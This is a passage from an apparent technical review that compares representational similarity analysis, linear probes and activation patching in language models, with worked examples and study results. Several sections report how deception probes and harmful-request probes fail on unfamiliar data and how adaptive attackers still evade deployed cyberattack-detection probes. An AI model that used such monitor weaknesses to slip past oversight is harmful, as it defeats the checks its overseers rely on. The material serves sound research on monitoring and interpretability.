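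To study grammar, Papadimitriou and Prince wrote hypothesis matrices. One matched words with the same part of speech, another matched words that share a Wiktionary tag, such as "transitive" or "informal", and a third matched verbs of the same class in VerbNet, a database that groups verbs by the sentence patterns they allow. In Pythia, alignment with all three peaked at around 15 per cent of training and then settled at a lower level. OLMo differed on part of speech, where alignment rose sharply at a similar point but then kept rising. A graded matrix that combined part of speech with Wiktionary tags fitted Pythia best, and alignment with it grew more steadily.

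The timing of these curves is better evidence than their height, because ties lower the maximum of Kendall's τ, as they do Spearman's. If 2 per cent of verb pairs shared a class, perfectly separating those pairs from the rest would give a τ of only about 0.20, even with the usual correction for ties.

Word frequency is a more serious complication. Papadimitriou and Prince divided the 1,000 most frequent words into ten groups and correlated each group's distances at every checkpoint with its distances at the end. The 100 most frequent words settled first. They were also the only group whose final arrangement had lost all correlation with its random starting arrangement. But the most frequent English words are mostly grammatical ones such as *the* and *of*, so the study cannot separate the effect of frequency from that of grammatical role. The same problem may affect the part-of-speech matrix,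 since some grammatical classes, such as determiners, consist largely of very common words. Alignment with a matrix of differences in frequency rank rose gradually throughout training. Controlling for that matrix would show how much of the grammatical alignment remains.

A plateau shows only that alignment with the chosen hypothesis has stopped changing, and the embeddings continued to move after the early plateaus. When Papadimitriou and Prince subtracted Pythia's distance matrix at 20,000 steps from the final one, the pairs whose distance had shrunk the most were largely rare technical nouns and their plurals, such as *qubit* and *qubits*. None of the hypothesis matrices represented this relation.

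A classifier could also have traced part of speech across the 339 checkpoints, but it would have needed retraining for each one. With RSA, the hypothesis matrix stays the same and only the distances need recalculating. Papadimitriou and Prince also repeated the semantic analysis with cosine and Euclidean distances and found nearly identical results.

### Word associations and hidden states

Psychologists study how people organise word meanings by asking what a word brings to mind, but they have no direct record of those meanings to compare with the answers. In a language model, researchers can examine both the answers and the activations, often called hidden states. Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, did this for eight instruction-tuned models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, using 5,000 common English nouns.

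The researchers gave the models two tasks. In forced choice, a model was given a cue word with up to 16 candidates and picked the two most closely related to it. Each cue had 313 trials, which together included each of the other nouns exactly once. In free association, the model produced five words in response to a cue, and the researchers repeated this 126 times per cue. The two tasks came to over 17.5 million trials.

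For each task, Schiekiera and colleagues counted how often each cue led to each response. They gave less weight to words that the model gave in response to almost every cue, then took the cosine between the rows for every pair of cues. Two cues are similar in the resulting matrix if the model responds to them with similar words, even if it never gives one in response to the other.

They measured hidden-state similarities with each noun in four kinds of context. For the first, they averaged the noun's vectors over 50 natural sentences. The other three each used a single prompt: a question about the word's meaning, the forced-choice instructions or the free-association instructions. At every layer they subtracted the average vector of all the nouns, because hidden states tend to share a common direction, which makes every cosine high. They then computed Pearson correlations over 500,000 sampled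 pairs of nouns.

The study included three baselines. Two were sets of word vectors, one from BERT and one from FastText, which provides fixed vectors much like GloVe's. The third, the cross-model consensus, averaged the hidden-state similarities of the seven other models over all their layers. The table gives mean correlations with the hidden states across models and layers.

| Compared with hidden states | All four contexts | 50 natural sentences | Single-prompt contexts |
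|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-model consensus | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.79–0.80 |
| Forced choice | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.43–0.46 |
| FastText | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Free association | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.18–0.20 |
| BERT | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

Forced choice matched the hidden states more than twice as well as free association did. Schiekiera and colleagues attribute this to the data each task produces. In free association, a model gave only about 22 different responses per cue on average, so the rows for two cues often had little in common. Forced choice tested every cue against the same 5,000 nouns. Consistent with this, compressing the free-association data into fewer dimensions improved its match with the hidden states. Task wording may also contribute, since the forced-choice prompt asks for the most "similar or closely related" words, which is close to what a similarity matrix measures.

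The best layer depended on the context. Alignment with forced choice peaked about 30 per cent of the way through the layers with the single prompts and about 72 per cent of the way through with natural sentences. The layer identified as the location of word meaning would therefore depend on the extraction method. The strength of the match also varied widely across models and contexts, from a mean of 0.55 for Gemma-2-9B with the forced-choice instructions to 0.08 for Qwen2.5-7B with natural sentences.

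Because the consensus score is high, forced choice may reveal little that is specific to the model that made the choices. Schiekiera and colleagues tested this with a regression that predicted hidden-state similarities for words it had not seen. With the three baselines as predictors, it explained 56.9 per cent of the variance on average. Adding both kinds of behaviour raised this to 58.7 per cent, and free association contributed almost none of the gain. The models' choices therefore carry some extra information about their hidden states, but not much once the other models' hidden states are available.

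The choices differed clearly between models. A classifier trained on forced-choice similarities was 99.96 per cent accurate at identifying which of the eight models had produced them, compared with 58.7 per cent for free association and 12.5 per cent by chance. This is consistent with the small gain in the regression, because a model can have a recognisable way of choosing words that reveals little about how its hidden states differ from those of other models.

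The main question would be hard to answer with a classifier because there is no property to use as a label. RSA could also compare spaces of different width. The hidden-state vectors had between 3,072 and 5,120 numbers, while a row of forced-choice counts had a column for each possible response word.

Schiekiera and colleagues suggest that researchers could also use forced choice to study closed models, which return text but don't expose their activations. That would require the relation they found to hold beyond the eight open models and common English nouns they tested. Their evidence is also correlational, and they propose intervening on particular activations as a follow-up.

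### Relations between distant subjects in larger models

In *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) applied RSA to concept representations averaged over many prompts in Gemma-2-2B and two larger models, OLMo-3.1-32B and Qwen3-32B. They tested whether models arrange related subjects in parallel ways even when the subjects lie far apart in activation space. Their main example compared 18 expressions for water, from *ice* to *steam*, with temperatures in degrees.

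The researchers made a vector for each concept from 72 prompts. Each prompt had one continuation that expressed the concept and one that did not, and the vector was the difference between the average activations for the two sets of continuations. They calculated the change from one concept to another, such as from icy water to boiling water, and paired it with the corresponding change from 1 °C to 100 °C. This gave 49 changes on each side. They compared every pair of changes within the water set, did the same within the temperature set, and correlated the two resulting matrices.

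At layer 10 of Gemma, the Spearman correlation was 0.62, which should be compared with the results from shuffled data rather than with zero. When Cowley and colleagues shuffled which temperature went with which water word, the correlation still averaged 0.31, because two changes that share an endpoint resemble each other under any pairing. Only 5 per cent of the shuffles exceeded 0.41.

Corresponding changes pointed in almost unrelated directions, with a mean cosine of 0.07. A probe trained to read temperature from the vectors for degrees might therefore fail on the water words. RSA could still detect the parallel because it compared directions only within each subject.

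The temperature result held at all nine depths tested in all three models. At all four depths tested, the arrangement of vectors for arguments also matched that for warfare, and the arrangement for importance matched that for size. The match between ideas and food was less reliable. Among five professions with corresponding roles, such as doctor and lawyer, only 2 of 10 pairs passed the test in Gemma.

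The shuffling test rules out an arbitrary pairing, but the temperature result could still have a more general explanation. Both sets run from low to high, and another numerical scale, such as weight in kilograms, might match the water words just as well. Although the method fits no weights, it still needs supervision, because someone has to supply texts with and without each concept. Many of the temperature vectors had little effect when the researchers added them to Gemma's activations to push its output towards the corresponding temperature, so it is uncertain how well they represent the concepts. Cowley and colleagues do not claim that the models use the parallel arrangements.

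RSA can give a modest score to information that a classifier recovers fairly well. In Llama-3.1-8B, *Beyond Language* reports a peak alignment of 0.165 with a matrix for shared concepts and 0.525 with one for shared surface form. Form appears to dominate on these figures, though the two matrices may have different maximum scores. Yet classifiers trained to identify the concept in one form and tested on another were right 53.9 per cent of the time, against 5.6 per cent by chance. A classifier can give more weight to the dimensions that carry the concept, whereas the standard cosine measure weights every dimension equally.

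## The case for fitting a classifier

Because a probe learns which dimensions of a prompt vector to use, it can detect properties that RSA misses. Many of the objections to probes come from this same freedom.

### Training and testing a linear probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a layer distinguishes prompts that ask for an antonym from prompts that ask for a synonym. Logistic regression takes the prompt vector x and computes

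p(antonym | x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + b))

The vector w holds one weight for each unit, and b is a constant. The probability is near 1 when w · x + b is large and positive, and near 0 when it is large and negative. If the probability is above 0.5, the probe labels the prompt "antonym". For a property with more than two values, the probe has a separate set of weights for each value and picks the value with the highest score.

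Training adjusts w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible, while the language model's weights stay fixed. Researchers often add a penalty on large classifier weights to limit overfitting. *Beyond Language* needed one because it had only about 54 training samples in each form, with 1,600 to 4,096 numbers per sample.

The researcher then tests the probe on prompts left out of training and compares its accuracy with chance. For eight equally common slopes, chance is 12.5 per cent. If one label applies to 80 per cent of the prompts, the probe has to beat 80 per cent, which is the score from always guessing that label. For their slope probe, Yousefi and colleagues repeated the random split into training and test prompts ten times so that the result did not depend on a single split.

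Advocates of probes can therefore answer the charge of overfitting with a measurement. Hypothesis alignment has no such built-in check, so researchers have to repeat the analysis on other prompts to find out whether the alignment holds there.

Because a probe labels each prompt separately, a researcher can also see which prompts it gets wrong, or run it on new prompts. Neither is possible with a single alignment score. Labelling a new prompt by finding the known prompts with the most similar activations amounts to using a nearest-neighbour classifier, which needs labelled examples like any other classifier.

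### A property that overall similarity misses

A layer can separate two classes perfectly and still have a hypothesis alignment close to zero. For example, a hypothetical layer might have 101 units. The first 100 vary randomly from prompt to prompt, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and are unrelated to the property. The last unit is 0.5 for every antonym prompt and −0.5 for every synonym prompt. It accounts for only 0.25 per cent of the layer's variance, but a probe that uses only this unit classifies every prompt correctly.

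Now compare two prompt vectors. Their dot product is the sum of 100 random products, plus 0.25 if the prompts share a relation or minus 0.25 if they don't. The random part averages 0 with a standard deviation of 10. Each vector has a length of about 10, so the cosines average 0.0025 for pairs that share a relation and −0.0025 for pairs that don't, with a spread of about 0.1. If half the pairs share a relation, the Pearson correlation with the hypothesis matrix is

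r ≈ 0.5 × (0.0025 + 0.0025) / 0.1 = 0.025

Standardising the units first would raise this only to about 0.10, because the last unit would still be one among 101.

With 1,000 prompts, even a score of 0.025 would be statistically significant, since shuffling the labels would produce scores within a few thousandths of zero. But most readers would take such a low score to mean that the layer barely represents the relation.

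The probe's advantage depends on having enough data. With only 100 training prompts, it could fit the labels using the random units alone and would then make many mistakes on new prompts. With 1,000 prompts, it almost certainly can't fit them that way, and training shifts the weight to the last unit.

### What theory says about similarity and decoding

The similarity matrix still contains the missing information, which RSA loses in its last step, when it reduces the matrix to one correlation. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte show that, if the noise is Gaussian, the full set of distances between activity patterns determines how well any feature can be decoded.

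Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, work out what a similarity score between two networks implies about linear decoding. Let X be a table of activations with one row for each of M inputs, after subtracting each unit's mean. Let z be a list of target values, one per input. The best linear readout has the weights

w* = (1/M) G(X)⁻¹ Xᵀ z

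where G(X) sets the penalty on the weights. If G(X) is the covariance matrix of the units plus a small constant on the diagonal, this is ridge regression, a standard probe for numerical targets. If G(X) is only a constant times the identity matrix, each unit's weight is proportional to its covariance with the target.

Harvey and colleagues then measure how closely the readouts from two networks agree on average over random targets. With the constant penalty, the normalised average equals linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), a relative of RSA that compares matrices of dot products. With the covariance matrix alone, it gives a score from canonical correlation analysis, another common way to compare networks.

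A high CKA therefore means that linear readouts from the two networks agree on average over a very wide range of possible targets, but they may still disagree about the specific property a researcher is studying. The result covers regression, not classifiers or RSA with cosines, so it applies only loosely to the studies described so far.

The two penalties do explain the results on the invented layer, though. If the labels are 1 and −1, ridge regression with a tiny penalty gives the last unit a weight of 2 and the others almost nothing, and so reproduces every label. The readout behind CKA doesn't adjust for the last unit's small variance. It gives that unit a weight of 0.5, up to a constant, and each of the other 100 a small random weight.

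*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines two representations as similar if each contains all the information about the input that the other does, regardless of their geometry. Multiplying the last unit by 100 would not affect similarity under this definition, but it would raise the hypothesis alignment from 0.025 to nearly 1.

### Memorisation that held-out sentences can miss

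Testing on new sentences doesn't catch every kind of memorisation, because the same words recur. A probe for parts of speech can learn that *table* is usually a noun and apply this in a new sentence, using the activations only to identify the word.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They randomly assigned each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags and used the same tag for that word in every sentence. The random tags follow no grammatical rule, so a probe can learn them only by memorizing each word's tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. Hewitt and Liang tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, an LSTM model.

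| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes were almost equally accurate on real tags, but the large non-linear one was far better at memorising. Even the linear probe learned much of the random assignment. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was then the most popular way of restraining probes, did not reliably help.

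Selectivity can also change the ranking of layers. Linear probes were slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6 against 97.2 per cent), but their selectivity was higher (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes may be slightly more accurate on the first layer because it makes the identity of the word easier to read.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs as well as how accurate it becomes. They imagine a sender who has the activations and the labels, and a receiver who has only the activations. The sender transmits a small first block of labels. Both then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to compress the next, larger block, and so on. If there are K possible labels and the first block has t₁ of them, the total number of bits is

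L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next block | activations, probe trained so far)

The total code length stays low when a clear pattern shows up early, but a probe that has to memorise words one by one keeps needing many bits. On ELMo's first layer, a probe with two hidden layers scored 97.5 per cent on real tags and 91.9 per cent on random ones, while the code lengths were much further apart, at 96 and 515 kilobits. On the input layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3 against 93.7 per cent), yet the real tags still had a shorter code (173 against 302 kilobits).

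*Probing via Prompting* (2022) criticises control tasks. Its method scored 74.48 per cent on random tags, which made it look unselective, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper attributes this contradiction to the assumption that activations can't contain the information needed for a random task. But each random tag depends on the word, so activations that identify the word do contain that information.

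Belinkov also notes that control tasks suit properties of words better than properties of whole sentences, but researchers have since adapted them. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from earlier positions in the chain, so a probe could do well from position alone. One control shuffles the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 probes in the main analysis outperform it.

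Repeated words can also distort RSA results. If a layer encodes only word identity, two occurrences of *table* will have similar activations and usually the same part of speech, which raises the alignment. A hypothesis matrix built from random tags would measure how much of the alignment comes from repeated words.

### Probes on unfamiliar data

A probe that relies on a misleading cue can still be highly selective, because randomising the labels breaks their link with the cue as well as with the property itself. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore goes too far when it takes high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. A more demanding test is to try the probe on data from another source, where the cue may be missing.

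*False Sense of Security* (2025) tested probes for harmful requests on prompts unlike those in their training data. On Gemma-3-27b-it, a probe was 100 per cent accurate on prompts like those in training, but only 16.5 per cent accurate on HarmBench and 21.7 per cent on AdvBench, two other collections of harmful requests. It was 79.2 per cent accurate on an unfamiliar set of harmless prompts, so it classified most unfamiliar prompts as harmless whether or not they were.

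More varied training data can greatly improve a probe's performance on unfamiliar text. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, studied probes that detect deceptive output in the Gemma 3 models. Each probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random deceptive example above a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing. The probes scored above 0.96 on clean benchmarks but failed when the data changed. After Kumar added other writing styles to the training data, the probes averaged about 0.98 on styles absent from that data, for both the 4-billion and the 27-billion-parameter model.

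Restricting the directions a probe can use may also help it generalize. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained deception probes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a small subset of the principal components of its activations. With a suitable subset, the probes did nearly as well on three unfamiliar datasets as probes trained on those datasets. The directions that ordinary probes weighted most heavily appeared to encode surface features of the training source. Finding the right subset without labels from the new data is harder. When a language model chose components based on the examples that activated them, the probes closed 78 per cent of the gap on one dataset and 25 per cent on another.

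The invented layer shows why this is partly a trade-off. A probe can pick out a faint direction that encodes the property, or just as easily one that encodes a quirk of the dataset. Either would barely affect an RSA score, so RSA has some protection against faint quirks but not against strong ones, such as a question format that affects much of the layer.

### Information that the model doesn't use

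Neither a probe nor RSA can show that a model uses the information in its activations. Belinkov and two colleagues trained models on data where a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so the property couldn't help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' activations.

Larger language models show a related gap. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) compares probes with prompting on tests of analogy. For rhetorical analogies, probes recovered information from open models that the models failed to use when prompted. For analogies between stories, probing and prompting these models gave similarly low scores, roughly 0.35 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking.

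A classifier's high selectivity or success on data from a new source would not show whether the model uses the information. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte write that calling an activity pattern a representation requires evidence that something downstream uses it, and that observational methods cannot provide this evidence.

### Both methods on the same activations

Few studies have run RSA and probes side by side. *Analyzing analytical methods* (Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi, 2020) used both to measure how well the layers of three speech models encoded phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language. A transformer and a recurrent network transcribed speech, and a second recurrent network matched spoken captions to pictures. Every analysis also included an untrained copy of the model with random weights.

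The first comparison used activations for a few milliseconds of sound. The probe predicted the phoneme at that moment, and the hypothesis matrix marked which pairs of moments had the same phoneme. RSA gave low correlations and barely distinguished trained models from untrained ones. Chrupała and colleagues suggest this may be because such a matrix is very unbalanced.

The probe's results could also mislead, because in the recurrent models it decoded phonemes nearly as well from the untrained copies as from the trained ones. Random weights still pass on much of the sound signal, and in a recurrent network they also mix in the signal from preceding moments. Without the untrained copies for comparison, a researcher would have credited training for information that was already in the sound.

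The second comparison pooled the activations over a whole utterance. The probe now predicted which phonemes occurred anywhere in it. For RSA, the similarity of two utterances a and b was

sim(a, b) = 1 − (edits needed to turn a into b) / (length of the longer one)

where an edit adds, removes or replaces one phoneme. Both methods now separated trained from untrained models clearly, and to about the same degree. They were not testing quite the same thing, since the edit measure depends on the order of the phonemes and the probe's labels don't. Chrupała and colleagues recommend always including untrained models and never relying on a single method.

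RSA may therefore have done poorly in the first comparison more because of the all-or-nothing hypothesis matrix than because of the method itself. The graded matrix worked better, but the pooling changed at the same time, so the study doesn't show which change made the difference.

Ormerod, Martínez del Rincón and Devereux (2021), in *Predicting Semantic Similarity Between Clinical Sentence Pairs Using Transformer Models*, ran both methods layer by layer on text models. They had trained five transformers to rate the similarity in meaning of sentence pairs from clinical records. Medical experts had rated each pair from 0 to 5. The researchers used linear regressions to predict the ratings of 412 test pairs from the activations, and RSA to compare the activations with a matrix of differences in rating.

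In BERT-Large, the vector for a special classification token matched the ratings much less well around layers 12 to 16 under both methods. The regression had only 412 pairs to learn from, but a lack of data is a less likely explanation for its drop because the RSA correlation, which involves no fitting, dropped too. For the difference between the two sentences' average vectors, the RSA signal was weaker than the regressions suggested.

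The best regression used layer 18 of XLNet and reached a correlation of 0.90 with the experts' ratings, compared with 0.84 for XLNet's own answers. Some of this difference may come from extra examples, because the regression learned from nine tenths of the test pairs at a time, while XLNet had learned only from the separate training set. Any remaining difference might suggest that XLNet loses useful information after layer 18.

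Ormerod and colleagues also tried a version of RSA that fits weights to combine several similarity matrices. Its best correlation with the ratings matrix was 0.54. This version is not parameter-free, and they tested it on held-out data, as they would a probe.

A study can also use the two methods to answer separate questions. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) uses probes to find the layers from which the correct answer to a multiple-choice question can be read before the model starts writing. It uses cosine similarity to measure how differently a model represents the same question when followed by a right or a wrong answer.

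### Probes on deployed models

Developers who want to catch harmful requests need to judge each one as it arrives. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. This work led the company to deploy such probes in public versions of Gemini.

A probe is cheap to run because it uses activations that the language model has already computed. Checking every request with a second model about as capable as the first might double the bill. The best probes performed about as well as a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending Gemini 2.5 Flash only the 8 per cent of requests on which the probe's score was inconclusive produced fewer errors than using either alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide.

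Long prompts caused the most trouble. The simplest probe scores every token and averages the scores, so a few harmful lines in a long document barely affect the result. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, raised too many false alarms on long inputs. Kramár and colleagues did better with a probe that takes the highest token score along each of several learned directions and adds those scores together. They avoided training on long prompts because it would have taken more than ten times the resources for similar results.

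Attackers who adapt their prompts to get past the probe remain a problem. The new designs did not significantly reduce their success rate.

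## The case for intervening on the model

Neither RSA nor a probe can show that a model uses the information in its activations. Some researchers therefore intervene by changing the activations that carry a property and checking whether the output changes.

### Properties that are present but unused

Some information in a transformer can't reach the answer. Suppose a ten-token prompt asks for an antonym, and the last layer's vector for the third token clearly encodes this request. The model computes the next token from the last layer's vector for the tenth token, and no later layer can move information there from the third. A probe on the third token's vector could be perfectly accurate and RSA could give a high alignment, but overwriting that vector with random numbers would not change the prediction.

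*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports a similar result for vision transformers that count the objects in an image. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the tokens that covered the objects, but replacing those tokens' activations no longer affected the model's answer. In the middle layers, replacing them changed the answer, even though probes recovered little about the count.

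A model can also use a vector without using every property encoded in it. If a later step computes a weighted sum w · h of the units in a layer, adding a vector d to h changes the sum by w · d, which is zero whenever d is at right angles to w, however long d is. Later layers compute thousands of such sums, so probably few directions have no effect at all, but some affect the sums far more than others. The cosine measure in RSA doesn't account for these differences.

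One way to test for use is to delete the property. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes how Elazar and colleagues did this in 2021. They trained a linear probe to find a direction u, of length 1, that carries the property, and removed that direction from every activation x:

x′ = x − (u · x) u

They repeated these two steps to remove further directions and then measured how much worse the model performed. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. A probe's accuracy on a property did not correlate with how much the task depended on that property.

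*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about models that judge whether statements are true. It splits the activation just before the answer into separate features, then ranks them by how heavily a probe weights them and, separately, by how strongly the model's choice between "true" and "false" responds to them. Many of the features the probe weighted heavily appeared to have little effect on the choice, although some influenced both the probe and the choice.

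### How activation patching works

Opiełka and colleagues explain activation patching with a prompt that lists pairs of opposites and then gives one word without its partner:

1. In the clean run, the prompt is hot → cold, big → small, clean → ?, and the model should answer *dirty*. The researcher records the output of each attention head at the last token.
2. In the corrupted run, the prompt is house → cold, eagle → small, clean → ?. The example pairs no longer share a relation, so the model has less reason to answer *dirty*.
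3. The researcher runs the corrupted prompt again, overwrites the output of one head with its output from the clean run, and lets the rest of the model compute as usual. If *dirty* becomes more probable, that head carries something that helps the model give the antonym.

The gain in probability is the head's causal indirect effect, or CIE. For head j in layer ℓ,

CIE(ℓ, j) = f(p̃ | a(ℓ, j) := ā(ℓ, j))[y] − f(p̃)[y]

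Here p̃ is the corrupted prompt, y is the correct answer, and f(p̃)[y] is the probability that the model gives y after that prompt. The sign := means replacing the head's output a(ℓ, j) with ā(ℓ, j), its average over many clean prompts of the same kind. If the probability of *dirty* is 0.04 on the corrupted prompt and 0.24 after the replacement, the CIE is 0.20. Averaging over prompts and tasks gives each head a single score. Full patching needs a separate run for every head and prompt, but faster approximations exist.

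The clean prompts contain different words, so averaging largely cancels out whatever is specific to one pair of words and leaves what the prompts have in common. That includes the relation, but also the language and layout of the question. The corrupted prompt has the same language and layout, so a head that carries "antonym" could score as well as one that carries "antonym in an open-ended English question".

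### Function vectors

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) used patching to find the heads that carry a task from the examples in a prompt to the answer. They kept the 10 heads with the highest average effect in GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, and the top 100 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. They then added up these heads' average outputs for one task to get a single vector, which they called a *function vector*.

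Function vectors can be used for steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations to push its output in a chosen direction. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-J answered 5.5 per cent of queries correctly across six tasks. Adding the task's function vector about a third of the way through the layers raised this to 57.5 per cent. In Llama 2, accuracy rose from 8.2 to 83.8 per cent. These figures cover only queries that the model could answer when given ten examples, so they measure how much of that ability one vector can restore.

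The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. After a phrase such as 'The word "x", means', GPT-J gave the opposite of x 1.5 per cent of the time without the antonym vector and 55.2 per cent of the time with it. Todd and colleagues concluded that function vectors are robust to changes in context. Later researchers often went further and treated a function vector as the model's representation of the concept itself.

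### Ranking the same heads by patching and by RSA

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025) questioned this in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*. In two Llama 3.1 models, the function vectors for multiple-choice prompts resembled one another, whichever concept the prompt was about. The researchers wondered whether patching had picked the wrong heads because they had tested it only on open-ended English prompts, so they repeated it for antonyms with French and multiple-choice prompts included. However, 89 per cent of the top 100 heads stayed the same.

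Their 2026 study extended the comparison to four models: Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 72 billion. Its 1,050 prompts covered seven relations between words, which the study calls concepts. Each concept appeared in three formats: open-ended prompts in English, open-ended prompts in French or Spanish, and multiple choice in English.

Opiełka and colleagues ranked every attention head in each model twice, once by patching, using the average causal indirect effect over all three formats, and once by RSA, using hypothesis alignment with the same-concept matrix. For each prompt, they then summed the outputs of the top K heads in each ranking. The patching ranking gave a function vector, and the RSA ranking gave what they call a *concept vector*.

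The function vectors grouped the prompts by format. An antonym prompt and a plural prompt had similar vectors if both were multiple choice, while an open-ended and a multiple-choice prompt about antonyms had vectors almost at right angles. The concept vectors grouped the prompts by concept, though format still had some effect. In Llama 70B, the mean cosine similarity within a format was 0.90 for function vectors and 0.55 for concept vectors.

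The researchers chose the concept-vector heads for their alignment with the same-concept matrix, which guarantees part of this contrast. But they did not choose the patching heads for any pattern of similarity, so the grouping by format is a real finding about the heads with the largest causal effects.

Opiełka and colleagues tested whether function vectors cluster by format because multiple-choice prompts call for a letter and open-ended prompts for a word. They added multiple-choice prompts that the model had to answer with a word, and the function vectors for these prompts still formed a separate cluster. They also examined three heads in Llama 70B that were among the ten most effective in every format. These heads grouped the multiple-choice prompts by concept, but the open-ended and multiple-choice vectors for the same concept were still nearly orthogonal. They conclude that function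 vectors represent something like "antonym in a multiple-choice question", whereas concept vectors represent "antonym".

### How much the two sets of heads overlap

The two sets of heads are described as "largely distinct" in the 2026 study's abstract and as "disjoint" in its list of contributions. The table shows how many heads are in both sets. The number in brackets is the overlap expected between two random sets of K heads, which is K² divided by the number of heads in the model.

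| Model | Heads | Top 20 | Top 50 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 1 (0.4) | 12 (2.4) | 28 (9.8) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5,120 | 0 (0.1) | 1 (0.5) | 6 (2.0) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 784 | 4 (0.5) | 15 (3.2) | 39 (12.8) |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 5,120 | 1 (0.1) | 3 (0.5) | 13 (2.0) |

The two methods' lists of top 20 heads in Llama 70B have no heads in common. This doesn't show that a head good at one thing tends to be bad at the other, because two random lists of 20 from 5,120 heads would also usually have none in common.

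With longer lists the overlap is clearly above chance. Opiełka and colleagues test it by asking how often two random lists of K heads, drawn from a model with N heads, would share at least x:

p = Σ C(K, t) C(N − K, K − t) / C(N, K), summed from t = x to K

C(K, t) is the number of ways to choose t heads out of K. For the 6 shared heads in the top 100 of Llama 70B, p is about 0.01. The overlap is significant at the usual 0.05 level in all four models at K = 100, in three of them at K = 50, and in Qwen 7B even at K = 20. "Disjoint" is therefore too strong for the longer lists, although 94 of the top 100 heads in Llama 70B differ.

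Layer depth could explain much of the excess overlap. Both kinds of head tend to lie in similar layers, but the test draws random heads from the whole model. If both lists came from the same third of the layers, chance alone would give about 29 shared heads in the top 100 for Llama 8B (28 observed), 6 for Llama 70B (6 observed) and 38 for Qwen 7B (39 observed). Only Qwen 72B would still have a clear excess, with 13 shared heads against an expected 6. A test that drew its random heads from the same layers as the real ones would settle whether depth explains the overlap.

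The patching list also becomes less meaningful as it gets longer. Most heads had effects close to zero and only a few had large ones, so a top 100 probably includes many heads that hardly affect the answer. The vectors in the steering experiments used one to five heads per model, and the published lists have no heads in common at that length.

### Steering across formats

Neither ranking shows what the vectors do when a researcher adds them to a model. Opiełka and colleagues tested this with ambiguous prompts that mixed two tasks. Three example pairs illustrated a concept such as antonyms, two were translations from English to French, and the model then had to complete one more pair. Without steering, it usually gave the French translation. The researchers tried to push it towards the other concept by adding a vector v, multiplied by a strength α, to the activation at the last token:

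h(ℓ) ← h(ℓ) + αv

Each vector v came from separate prompts in one of the three formats. The ambiguous prompts were open-ended and mostly in English, so only vectors from open-ended English prompts matched the test format. Function vectors had the larger effect when the formats matched, but they often lost much of it when the formats differed, especially if they came from multiple-choice prompts. Concept vectors had smaller effects that were more consistent across formats.

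In one example, Llama 70B had to complete *salty*. Before steering, it gave a 49 per cent probability to the first token of the French word for salty and 2 per cent to *sweet*. The table shows the tokens whose probability rose most after steering, in percentage points.

| Vector and the prompts it came from | Largest gain | Next largest |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector, open-ended English | *sweet* +56 | *fresh* +16 |
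| Function vector, open-ended French | *su* +31 | *dou* +27 |
| Function vector, multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | *A* +1 |
| Concept vector, open-ended English | *sweet* +49 | *fresh* +8 |
| Concept vector, open-ended French | *sweet* +54 | *fresh* +9 |
| Concept vector, multiple choice | *sweet* +35 | *fresh* +12 |

The pieces *su* and *dou* are presumably the beginnings of *sucré* and *doux*, two French words for sweet. The function vector from French prompts therefore carried the language as well as the antonym relation. The one from multiple-choice prompts mainly made the model start an answer such as "(a)". All three concept vectors favoured *sweet*.

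This example is favourable to concept vectors because Opiełka and colleagues chose the number of heads and the strength α on antonym prompts, using the average effect over all three formats. The settings therefore suit antonyms and favour consistency across formats. In a more independent test, the prompts mixed pairs of Spanish antonyms with translations into English, and concept vectors from English prompts pushed the model towards the Spanish antonym. The vectors seem to strengthen the antonym relation while the prompt determines the language.

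The study also measures consistency directly, by comparing the model's predictions after steering with vectors from different formats. If p(x) is the probability of token x after steering with a French or multiple-choice vector, and q(x) is its probability after steering with the English one, the difference is

D = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

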